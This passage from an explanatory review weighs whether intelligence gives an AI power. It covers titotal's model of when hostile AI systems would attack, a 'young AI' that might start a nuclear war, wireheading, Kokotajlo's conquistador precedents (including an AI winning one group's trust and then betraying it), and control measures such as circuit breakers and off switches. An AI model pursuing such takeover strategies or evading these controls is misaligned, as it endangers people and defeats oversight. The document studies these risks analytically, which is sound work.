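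Barak and Edelman illustrate this with an AI adviser and an AI chief executive. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and its human boss could then check whether the share went up. The chief executive might propose a plan that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, could be justified only by an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. The company would have to follow the plan blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to that. They also expect unforeseen events to spoil such plans. As evidence from humans, they cite the fact that Swedish chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than doctors do.

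They add an argument about training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards they bring. Suppose that the reward comes only after H steps, and that each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

$$(1-p)^H$$

If the chance of failure at each step is 1%, the chance of getting through every step is about 37% for 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can return a country to an earlier state. Barak and Edelman wrote this when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. This argument is weaker than the one about prediction, because trainers can reward progress along the way, whereas better methods can't make an unpredictable world predictable.

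One reader replied that an AI needs only a single long-range plan that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. That asks too much of them, since they say only that their claims are more likely true than false. A more serious objection is that power doesn't always require a long plan. An agent could make money this month, use it to rent more computers next month, and change course whenever something unexpected happened. Each step would be useful in itself and easy to evaluate, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at tasks like that. Their argument is therefore much stronger against elaborate schemes that depend on foreseeing everyone's reactions than against a gradual accumulation of money and influence.

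### Withholding power from capable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the danger into two steps. Greater capability may give an AI system more power, and a powerful system may escape human control. In their account, people who fear superintelligence have little hope of preventing the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to keep a powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

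Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs. Auditors examine a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Circuit breakers halt it automatically if it crosses a safety limit, and designers make its actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. In 2014, Davis similarly recommended using conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, and putting an off switch inside every robot where the robot couldn't reach it.

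How much a capable AI can do depends partly on the access people allow it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* observes that a small data centre running a very capable AI could do nothing of interest in the middle of the Amazon jungle, and might achieve little in 17th-century London. Today it could rent computers fairly anonymously and impersonate people in text, voice and video. Nintil concludes that people could improve humanity's odds in a conflict with AI by making society more resilient. But the essay also argues that speed, memory and better planning would be enough to make a hostile AI dangerous, even if it invented no radically new technology.

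People also have to want to withhold power from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. However, accidents on public roads are easy to see, and a regulator was able to punish Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies in many industries have neglected safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have strong reasons to give machines power quickly.

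Firms may hand over power without meaning to. According to *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan expects AI to take over most of the decisions made by a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. The executive would keep the legal right to refuse the AI's advice, but if following it usually made money, the board might come to see a refusal as a mistake.

### Denying that intelligence gives power, or relocating it

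Patel and Grace mostly attribute the power of intelligence to large groups rather than individuals. In their examples, intelligence did help to build an empire and fill Bob's kitchen, but it was the intelligence of many people. This is a good argument against the idea that one slightly superhuman machine would soon overpower everyone, but a poor one against the idea that a large population of machines would. Grace says that the outcome probably depends on how much thinking AI systems can do in total, and on how much of it they direct towards their own goals. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

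In the comparison with people who use AI tools, power also shifts to whoever has the tools, and people without them could still lose a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control doesn't depend on intelligence being weak, since restricting a capable system would have little point if it could not gain power.

Barak and Edelman's argument about long-range strategy does deny, in a limited way, that intelligence gives power. If nobody can predict an event, a million cooperating copies of an agent can't predict it either. Davis denies only that power must rise in step with intelligence, so more intelligence could still bring large gains in particular cases.

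Grace also points out that the usual argument for AI risk seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual's abilities and have somewhat different interests from the rest of us, but few people expect them to destroy humanity. This may be because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or report a crime. The automated firms Patel expects would have no such employees.

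## The case that a capable agent could destroy itself by misjudgement

According to the self-destruction objection, we can't count on a capable machine to use its abilities sensibly. Forecasts of an AI takeover, and most replies to them, assume that it would. The argument has the following steps.

1. Lasting success requires good judgement as well as capability.
2. An agent can be highly capable and still have poor judgement.
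3. Some mistakes are irreversible.
4. A very capable agent may therefore destroy or disable itself before, during or after its rise to power.

A trader, for example, may pick shares brilliantly for ten years and then, though no less skilled, go bankrupt in the eleventh after borrowing heavily on one bad estimate.

Almost nobody would deny that a clever machine could ruin itself by misjudgement, as clever people sometimes do. This possibility affects forecasts only if the machine is likely to ruin itself before it has made its position secure.

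*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), gives some support to the second premise with a thought experiment. Engineers copy the brain of a bricklayer called Bob into a computer. Bob drinks, gambles and is certain that the Earth is flat. The copy can attempt any task that a person can, and its owners can run millions of copies without food or sleep, so it could transform the economy. It could also decide to conquer the world, but it would probably fail because of its false beliefs and poor self-control. The example shows that general intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement. But Bob isn't especially capable, so it doesn't show that a machine far above the human level could judge as badly. To support that claim, titotal argues that AI abilities are uneven: a system might be superhuman at mathematics and no better than a foolish person at geopolitics.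 Whether judgement tends to improve with ability is an empirical question.

An agent could ruin itself in at least three ways. It could start a conflict and lose, alter itself for the worse, or try something fatal in order to learn.

### Starting a conflict and losing it

An AI that planned to seize power would have to decide when to act. If it acted too early, it would lose and its owners would delete it. If it waited, people might discover the plan or replace the system, or a rival AI with different goals might act first. It would have to predict how governments, armies and billions of people would react to something that has never happened. It might also need to know whether an untested weapon would work. titotal points out that an AI couldn't answer many of these questions without large experiments, which might expose the plan.

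Agents usually get good at estimating things they can check often. A system that writes advertisements can see within hours whether people click on them, and correct itself. But no system can fight humanity many times and learn from the results. An AI could therefore be very well calibrated on everything its developers tested, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and still be badly wrong about its chances in a conflict.

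Suppose many AI systems make this estimate separately. The one with the lowest estimate of how much preparation it needs will attack first, and that estimate will usually be much too low. An AI that wrongly believes it can win is therefore likely to act before one that can. titotal names the effect after Leeroy Jenkins, a player in a well-known video of the game World of Warcraft. Jenkins charges at the monsters while the rest of his team is still planning, and the monsters kill the whole team.

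titotal illustrates this with a simple model of 1,000 hostile AI systems that start plotting at the same time. Each needs ten years to gather enough resources for, say, an 80% chance of victory, but none of them knows this. Their estimates follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them are within two years of the truth. On such a curve, one value in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates is therefore typically about

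$$10 - 2 \times 3.09 \approx 3.8 \text{ years}$$

When titotal ran the model many times, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years. The systems are good forecasters on average, but the first attacker has less than half the preparation it needs.

With 10 systems, the same shortcut gives about 7.4 years, close to the 7.5 in titotal's simulation. The first attack is well prepared only if every system waits long enough. Each has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that none does is one in 8 for three systems and one in 1,024 for ten.

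In another version, developers release new systems over five years. The preparation needed falls from ten years for the earliest systems to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the estimates falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the first attacks came before the best systems were released, half of them within 1.7 years, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early.

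The result reverses if conquest is extremely hard at first. titotal also tried spreading the releases over fifty years, while the preparation needed for conquest fell from a hundred years to one. Even the rashest early systems were still preparing when later, better ones had prepared long enough and attacked. When the preparation needed started at seventy years instead, the first attack was premature again.

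titotal offers these figures as illustrations and not as predictions. The model leaves out an important number, which is the chance of winning after only 3.8 years of preparation. If that chance is 1%, the first attack will almost certainly fail. If it is 60%, a premature attempt will usually succeed, even though the AI was wrong to think it had reached 80%.

In the model, systems also don't correct for their own likely error. Companies bidding for oil fields face a similar problem, because the company that most overrates a field tends to bid the most and win it. Economists call this the winner's curse, and experienced bidders allow for it by bidding less than they think the field is worth. AI systems could similarly add years to their estimates. If all 1,000 added six years, the first attack would typically come at about 9.8 years, which is nearly the right time. But if fifty of them added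 nothing, it would typically come at about 5.9 years. The correction works only if almost every system makes it, and waiting six more years is dangerous for a system with rivals.

### Would a capable AI wait?

The online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* opens with doubt that we would see a failed takeover. The argument is that only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to do any frightening damage from one too strong to fail, and that a system within that range would probably know it and wait. Another contributor asked whether the same was true of humans, since hardly anyone could take over a country but many people could kill a large number of others. The range is therefore narrow for attempts that nearly succeed, but much wider if we count any attack that does serious harm.

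The prediction that an AI would wait assumes that it learns to estimate its chances before it becomes able to win. It could also become able to win first, and neither order requires a sudden jump in ability.

Some failed attempts would involve no misjudgement. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning today. In a year its chance would be 60%, but there is a 90% chance that its developers will have replaced it by then. Waiting gives it only a 6% chance overall, so it does better to attack now, even though it will probably fail. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* includes one contributor's estimate of about 5% for something like this, in which an AI attacks knowing that its chance of success is 1%. An AI that valued victory highly enough might attack at odds of a million to one. These agents would judge their chances correctly, so strictly speaking they are not examples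 of the self-destruction objection, but outside observers might be unable to tell them from agents that had misjudged.

titotal considers several other ways in which the first attack might not come from a weak system.

- An AI might improve so fast that it went from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker system had attacked. titotal accepts that the argument would then fail, but thinks such rapid improvement very unlikely. It might also require a certain level of ability, in which case systems below that level could still attack first.
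- There might be very few AI systems. But successive versions of one system count separately. GPT-10 might be a perfect conqueror, but nobody will build it if GPT-8 has already rebelled and the authorities have closed the company.
- AI systems might be very cautious and wait until they were 99.999% sure of winning. Some might, but titotal sees no reason to expect it of all of them.
- The more patient systems might agree to wait, and stop the rash ones. titotal doubts that thousands of systems with different training would trust one another enough. Even if nine in ten were perfectly rational, they couldn't be sure which ones. People might also discover the conspiracy, and a member could gain a great deal by betraying it.

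The last reply is weaker if the systems are copies of each other, since copies would find it easier to predict one another's actions.

### The chance that one agent survives

A large number of AI systems makes a premature attempt more likely, but it also makes it more likely that at least one system avoids ruin. Suppose that 20 agents each have a 90% chance of destroying themselves, and that what happens to one doesn't affect the others. The chance that at least one survives is

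$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If each agent independently has a 90% chance of destroying itself, seven agents are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one survives. With 20 agents and a 99% chance of self-destruction each, the chance of a survivor would still be 18%. Anyone who expects self-destruction to remove the threat from AI must therefore think that each agent is almost certain to destroy itself, or that there will be few agents.

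However, the survivor might not have conquered anything, and might have survived because it never tried. In the calculation, every agent also gets its chance regardless of what happened to the others. In reality, the first failure might lead people to shut down the remaining agents, or might wreck the power supply they all use. It could also provoke further attacks. titotal thinks other hostile systems might strike at once because they expected a crackdown.

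Both this calculation and the first-mover model assume that the agents' errors are independent, but many AI agents may be copies of a few models, because training a leading model costs far more than running another copy of it. A thousand exact copies with the same information would all make the same estimate. That estimate would be too high half the time, and then nobody would attack early.

If the systems are only partly similar, the effect is smaller. The estimates in titotal's model have a standard deviation of 2 years, and so a variance of 4. Suppose that 3 of this variance comes from an error all the systems share and 1 from each system's own error. The individual errors then have a standard deviation of 1 year, so the earliest of 1,000 attacks typically comes at about 6.9 years instead of 3.8. The shared error could move that date by a couple of years in either direction.

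Similarity can reduce the chance of a survivor even more sharply. Suppose a design has an 80% chance of containing a flaw that ruins every copy, and each copy has a 50% chance of ruining itself if the flaw is absent. Each copy still has a 90% chance of ruin, but the chance that at least one of 20 survives is about 20%, compared with 88% if the copies failed independently. Similar systems are therefore less likely to produce an early failed attack and more likely to all fail together. Companies train copies further for different tasks, which may give them different weaknesses, so complete independence and complete similarity are both extreme cases.

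### Altering itself for the worse

An AI that can rewrite its own software can also damage it. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) argues that no AI would be perfect, however advanced, and that a long process of self-improvement would probably make its decisions unstable. An AI might deceive itself, check its work so obsessively that it never finished anything, or contain parts that pursued conflicting goals. It might also tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing the work the reward is for, a failure called wireheading that Yampolskiy compares to human addiction. The paper supports the claim that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how common each would be.

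Wireheading, in which an AI stimulates its own reward signal, is a mistake only if the AI wanted something else, such as to cure a disease. An AI that wanted only a high reward has succeeded, though it may now be unable to defend itself. In either case, the AI may stop pursuing power.

An agent that alters itself has to evaluate the change with its present judgement, and then evaluate the result with whatever judgement the change has left it. Other risky decisions don't have this difficulty. A change that makes the agent overconfident may also make it confident that the change was good. Theorems on self-modifying agents describe some of these failures exactly.

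An agent can protect itself by testing each change on a copy and keeping the old version running to inspect the new one. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but less well for faults that appear only in rare situations, such as a conflict, or when the new version persuades or overpowers its inspector.

Testing also takes time, which an AI with rivals may not have. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about a hundred teams were trying to build general AI, all within two years of each other. If the teams were evenly spaced, each would be about seven days ahead of the next. Turchin and Denkenberger thought this might be too short for the leading AI to test new versions of itself and gain a decisive lead. The even spacing is an assumption, though, and an AI with a year's lead could be much more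 careful.

An AI could also fail after taking over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might halt because of a technical fault or a philosophical problem. If it had already removed all its rivals and engineers, nobody would be left to restart it. Turchin and Denkenberger consider such a halt unlikely, and expect the danger from AI to peak between the first self-improving system and AI gaining global power.

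### Trying something fatal in order to learn

A person who eats every kind of mushroom in a wood to learn which are poisonous will die before they can use what they learn. A machine that learns by trying unfamiliar actions faces the same problem, which mathematicians have studied in exploring agents. If each new action has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has only about an even chance of surviving 69 of them. An agent that never tries anything new avoids this risk but may miss something it needs to know.

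The danger is greater for an agent that doesn't understand what it depends on. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* includes a scenario in which an AI unplugs the machine it runs on, or destroys a data centre without realising that this will shut it down. It might keep no backups because it wouldn't see why it could need them. Such ignorance is hard to believe in a system that has learned from human writing, which contains plenty about computers and power cuts. An AI is more likely to miss a less obvious dependence. It might kill the people who run its power stations and chip factories because it wrongly thinks it can run them itself. It would then win the conflict but stop working when a part broke that it couldn't replace.

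AI systems have good ways to avoid many fatal experiments. They can learn from records of other people's mistakes, as most people learn which mushrooms are poisonous. They can also run simulations, or have one copy take the risk while others watch, and losing that copy may matter little to them. But a simulation of how humans would respond to an attack is only as accurate as the AI's understanding of humans, which may be what it wants to test. And spare copies don't help if the experiment alerts the authorities to all of them, or breaks something they all depend on, like the electricity grid.

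### Failures as warnings

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI has goals its makers didn't intend. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* requires the event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed the danger. One contributor objected that this standard was so high that even COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about worse pandemics. If warning shots are defined by people's reactions, they get people's attention by definition, but whether a particular failure would do so, and what governments would then do, are separate questions.

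Warning shots could come from a premature attempt, but also from a well-meaning AI's error. titotal imagines a military drone that mistakes a paintball club for enemy soldiers, and a delivery system that sends smallpox to a food laboratory. Human criminals could also cause a warning shot if they believed exaggerated claims about their AI and used it in an attack that it couldn't carry out.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that superintelligences don't give warning shots, because an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any warning would therefore come from a much weaker AI. This follows partly from their definition of a superintelligence as an AI that outdoes humans in every important domain, which presumably includes judging its own chances. Their argument is also compatible with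 titotal's claim that weaker systems will attack before a superintelligence exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree more with titotal about whether people would recognise the warning. They say that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence wouldn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the early signs may look trivial. titotal accepts that the first attacker may be laughably bad, because a system that is bad at estimating its chances is probably bad at fighting too. But titotal thinks that if there were many hostile systems, stronger attacks would follow and people would eventually understand what was happening.

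### Harm to everyone else

The self-destruction objection doesn't by itself imply that humans are safe, because an agent that destroys itself may also destroy others. titotal notes that many would-be conquerors failed but still caused enormous bloodshed.

Limited ability could even make an AI more deadly. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a "young AI", which is slightly more capable than humans and afraid that its owners or rivals will stop it. With no time to look for an elegant plan, it might start a nuclear war, release a fairly simple biological weapon or use a computer virus to take over robots. An AI advanced enough to build its own microscopic machines could probably take control without killing anyone, though it might still kill people afterwards.

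An AI that disabled itself without attacking anyone could also do great harm if people relied on it. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that as power generation, transport and food production come to depend on computers, switching the computers off would leave people without food, heating or medicine.

The risk to humanity from repeated failures could add up. If 20 agents each have a 90% chance of destroying themselves, we should expect about 18 failures. If each failure had a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have only about a 40% chance of surviving all 18. This assumes that people learn nothing from the early failures, so the later ones carry the same risk.

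## What human evolution, history and careers show about intelligence and power

Humans are the only generally intelligent beings with a long history, so people on every side of this dispute use them as evidence. Some compare humans with other apes, some compare people who differ in ability, and some look at how small groups came to rule large ones.

### Toddlers and apes

Humans' larger brains might make them better than other apes at every kind of thinking, from remembering to planning. Or they might mainly make humans better at learning from other people, so that humans pick up their other skills from the society they grow up in. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these two possibilities by giving the same tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking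 for about a year but were years away from school.

Each child and ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The ten physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved and judging which of two quantities was larger. The six social tasks included solving a problem after watching someone else solve it and working out what a person was trying to do. The table shows how often each group succeeded, including on some of the individual tasks.

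| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but succeeded about twice as often on the social ones. If larger brains improved all thinking equally, the children should have led by a similar margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them, and that children use these to acquire their other skills.

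Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have favoured the children, though earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of development ahead. The experiment therefore shows which human advantage appears first, but not how far an adult human who had never been taught would outdo a chimpanzee at physical reasoning. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That skill would be closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

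Social skill doesn't bring power by itself either. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, but dogs have not become powerful.

### Explorers who starved where other people lived well

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success mostly to cumulative culture. Some of his best-known evidence concerns explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships to the Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage, a sea route around the north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016), a magazine article named after Henrich's book, describes how the last of the crew starved in an area where Inuit had lived comfortably for generations, near a bay whose Inuit name means "lots of fat". Franklin's men were mostly young and healthy, but in three years they didn't work out how to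 feed themselves or keep warm.

John and James Ross had taken a smaller party to a nearby region about a decade earlier. According to Bayne's *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*, they made friends with an Inuit community, learned about its clothing, food, shelter and transport, and came home safely after four winters. There is no reason to think Ross's men were more intelligent than Franklin's. What they learned from the Inuit helped them survive, although their smaller party was also easier to feed. OpenEvo's *Lost explorers*, a teaching page about Henrich's work, describes similar deaths among explorers in Australia, where people had lived for thousands of years.

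These cases show that ordinary human intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge, at least for a few years. A much more intelligent castaway might have worked out how to hunt seals, but some knowledge would be hard for anyone to discover alone. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's point that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can cause serious harm over time. A cook who left out part of the process might notice nothing wrong for years. Intelligence would help only if the cook suspected the food and had some way to test it. A modern chemist could test it, but with instruments that generations of other people developed.

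The contributions of culture and reasoning are also difficult to separate. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, ran a computer experiment in which people and simple learning programs made virtual tools. Groups produced more complex tools than any isolated person could in the same time, but the humans' reasoning ability was also important for inventing new ones. If culture and reasoning each make the other more productive, the credit can't be divided into separate shares.

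### The disputed case of Tasmania

Henrich also used a mathematical model to explain how a society could lose technology without becoming less intelligent. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia after the last ice age, and its people later stopped making some of their tools. In the model, everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. But the copies vary, by an amount β, so someone occasionally does better than the original. The expected change in average skill from one generation to the next is

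$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill grows only if there are enough learners for the best copy to improve on the original. The population needs to be larger than about 600 if α is seven times β, and larger than about 1,700 for a slightly harder skill, with α eight times β. A small, isolated society would therefore tend to lose its most difficult skills first.

Critics have questioned both the model and the example. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* identifies two strong assumptions that the result depends on: exceptional skill is more common than on a bell curve, and learners strongly prefer to copy the most skilled people. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports that more realistic assumptions make the effect of population size much smaller, and that some small societies have kept highly complex technologies. Tasmanians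 may not be a good example of decline. They lost simple bone tools, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* points out that they made more complex things, including clothes and canoes.

Tests of the population effect have had mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. But a review quoted in *Expanding the causal menu* counted more than two thirds of such tests as failures. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population size did.

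In an experiment with paper planes, people who could study one other person's plane made planes that flew further over successive generations. People who could study two or four planes had better designs to copy but made no such progress. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* suggests that the extra designs may have overloaded their working memory. An AI might not have the same memory limit. Still, these results give reason to doubt forecasts that a million copies of an AI would invent things a million times as fast as one.

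The case for cumulative culture doesn't depend on Tasmania. The evidence from the explorers and the experiments with apes supports the sceptics' claims about the past fairly strongly. The gap in power between humans and chimpanzees is far larger than an individual human brain could produce alone, as Grace's Stone Age genius illustrates. The same evidence does much less to support the sceptics' forecasts about AI, because a system trained on human writing would resemble Ross more than Franklin.

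### Ability and success among people

Sweden used to test almost all its young men for military service, which lets researchers compare their abilities at 18 with their later careers. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, did this for nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies, using cognitive ability, height and noncognitive ability (traits such as persistence and emotional stability). The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on a combination of the three. Chief executives differed from other highly skilled professionals most in noncognitive ability.

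In a group of a million men, the top 5% is 50,000 men who would do at least as well as the median head of a large company, and hardly any of them will ever run one. In a 2014 version of the study, Adams and colleagues found that these chief executives were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that their traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between their pay and everyone else's. Connections, ambition and luck could each explain some of the rest.

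In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the cognitive test scores and pay of 59,000 Swedish men. Ability and pay rose together for most of the range, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. The study covered only men in one country, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) noted that the highest earners might still differ in non-cognitive abilities.

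*Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* instead found that the link between average ability and average earnings becomes steeper near the top. This held both for average earnings at each level of ability and for average ability at each level of earnings. The plateau is therefore not established for high earners in general.

Even if the plateau is real, it doesn't show that additional ability stops raising income. If a few people inherit fortunes regardless of their ability, they will lower the average ability of the richest group, but a more able person can still expect to earn more than a less able one. To measure the effect of ability, researchers have to compare what people at different levels of ability achieve.

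The psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow and their colleagues followed American children who scored in the top 1% for their age on mathematical tests. The tests were designed for much older students, so they were hard enough to separate the very able from the exceptionally able. Decades later, those in the top quarter of this group had produced more patents and scientific publications than those in the bottom quarter, even among people with the same kind of degree. So more ability still helps with some kinds of work at the top of the human range. Patents aren't the same as power, as Patel's remark about physicists suggests, but a society that produces more of them may become more powerful.

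### Why weak correlations can mislead

Adams and colleagues found only fairly low correlations between chief executives' traits and their pay. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. It usually falls when researchers study only people who have already passed some selection, an effect that statisticians call range restriction. If r is the correlation in the whole population, and the selected group has only a fraction u of the population's spread in ability, the correlation within the group is

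$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

Suppose that ability has a correlation of 0.5 with success in the population, and that a profession admits only the most able 1%. If ability is normally distributed, its standard deviation among members is about 0.31 times that in the population, and its correlation with success within the profession is only about 0.18. An extra unit of ability still adds as much to success as it does in the whole population, but members differ too little in ability for it to explain much of the difference in their success.

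The whole human population is also a restricted range when we compare humans with machines. Suppose the correlation between ability and success among all humans is only 0.3. Someone ten standard deviations above average in ability could then expect to be three standard deviations above average in success, which would put them in about the top 0.1%. That assumes the relationship stays the same far beyond the ability of anyone ever tested. It could level off because success depends on other people's cooperation, or become steeper because such a mind would find options nobody else had considered, and we can't infer which from the correlation among humans.

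Patel also relied on Garett Jones's claim that average IQ matters more for countries than for individuals, but the data behind such comparisons are poor. The best-known collection, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, used small and unrepresentative samples for many countries and estimated missing scores from those of neighbouring countries. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies and found that Lynn had left out many samples with higher scores, without a consistent rule. Average scores also rose by several points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Schooling and health probably explain much of the rise. Comparisons of national IQ are therefore almost no evidence that intelligence gives societies power.

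Evidence from careers about who gets to the top of human organisations slightly favours the view that people overestimate the importance of intelligence, because chief executives have good but not exceptional abilities. Lubinski and Benbow's results on scientific work favour the opposite view. Neither finding is strong evidence about superhuman AI.

### Small groups that seized empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used history to argue that an AI would not need almost godlike abilities to defeat a much stronger world.

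- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage in an ambush. The Spanish then ruled through him and later through other puppet rulers.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had taken a string of important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

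Kokotajlo thinks that better technology only partly explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. The invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he notes that Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas knew nothing about the fate of the Aztecs.

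Historians object to the idea that a few Spaniards defeated an empire. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviewed eight recent books and called it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards did it. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, so at most about one soldier in 80 was Spanish. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so the two armies may have been about the same size.

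The allies also had their own aims. Dyck describes how groups such as the Tlaxcalans, longstanding enemies of the Aztecs, joined the Spaniards because they found the Spaniards useful. The historian Matthew Restall has come to regret the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances and brought the Spaniards in. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the conquest was in many respects a civil war.

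Kokotajlo can accept most of this. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing more allies for the next battle. So a newcomer never has to be stronger than everyone at once. But this works only where people are already divided and some of them want the newcomer's help.

The role of disease is harder to assess. Smallpox reached Mexico during the war, and an epidemic had helped to start the Inca civil war that Pizarro exploited. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. Cortés had ruled through the captive Aztec emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and it killed many of his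 allies too. However, one of Kokotajlo's main sources was the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott, and Dyck's essay criticises Prescott's tradition of treating Europeans as the main actors. Kokotajlo concedes that disease mattered a good deal in Peru, because without the epidemic Pizarro might have faced a united empire.

Afonso had no help from disease, so his case is Kokotajlo's best reply to the objection about disease. But he took ports rather than trying to conquer whole empires. He also had excellent ships and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. One of Kokotajlo's critics added that the Portuguese remained a minor power in India and achieved little in China or Japan.

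The famous successes also make such attempts look safer than they were. Kokotajlo estimated that between six and twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the wars in Mexico and Guatemala, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. He led his party across the snow-covered Andes but found that a rival Spaniard had got there first. Alvarado survived, but many of the Indigenous people he had forced to come with him died in the cold. This is a fair example of a capable leader whose bad judgement ruined his bid for power and mostly harmed other people.

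The conquests are good evidence that an agent with few resources can gain power over a much larger society, but weak evidence that intelligence was the reason. The conquerors had ships, steel and horses that earlier generations had developed or bred, and experience that their opponents lacked. An AI could inherit comparable technology, but nobody has experience of taking over the modern world, so an AI would have to make up for that by reasoning.

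The sceptics have more historical support on the importance of cooperation. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might take power by advising one group of humans against another, and end up ruling both. It would need that group's trust only until the war was won. The Spaniards had treaties with the Tlaxcalans and other allies, and later broke them.

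## How far skill makes up for fewer resources: chess at a handicap

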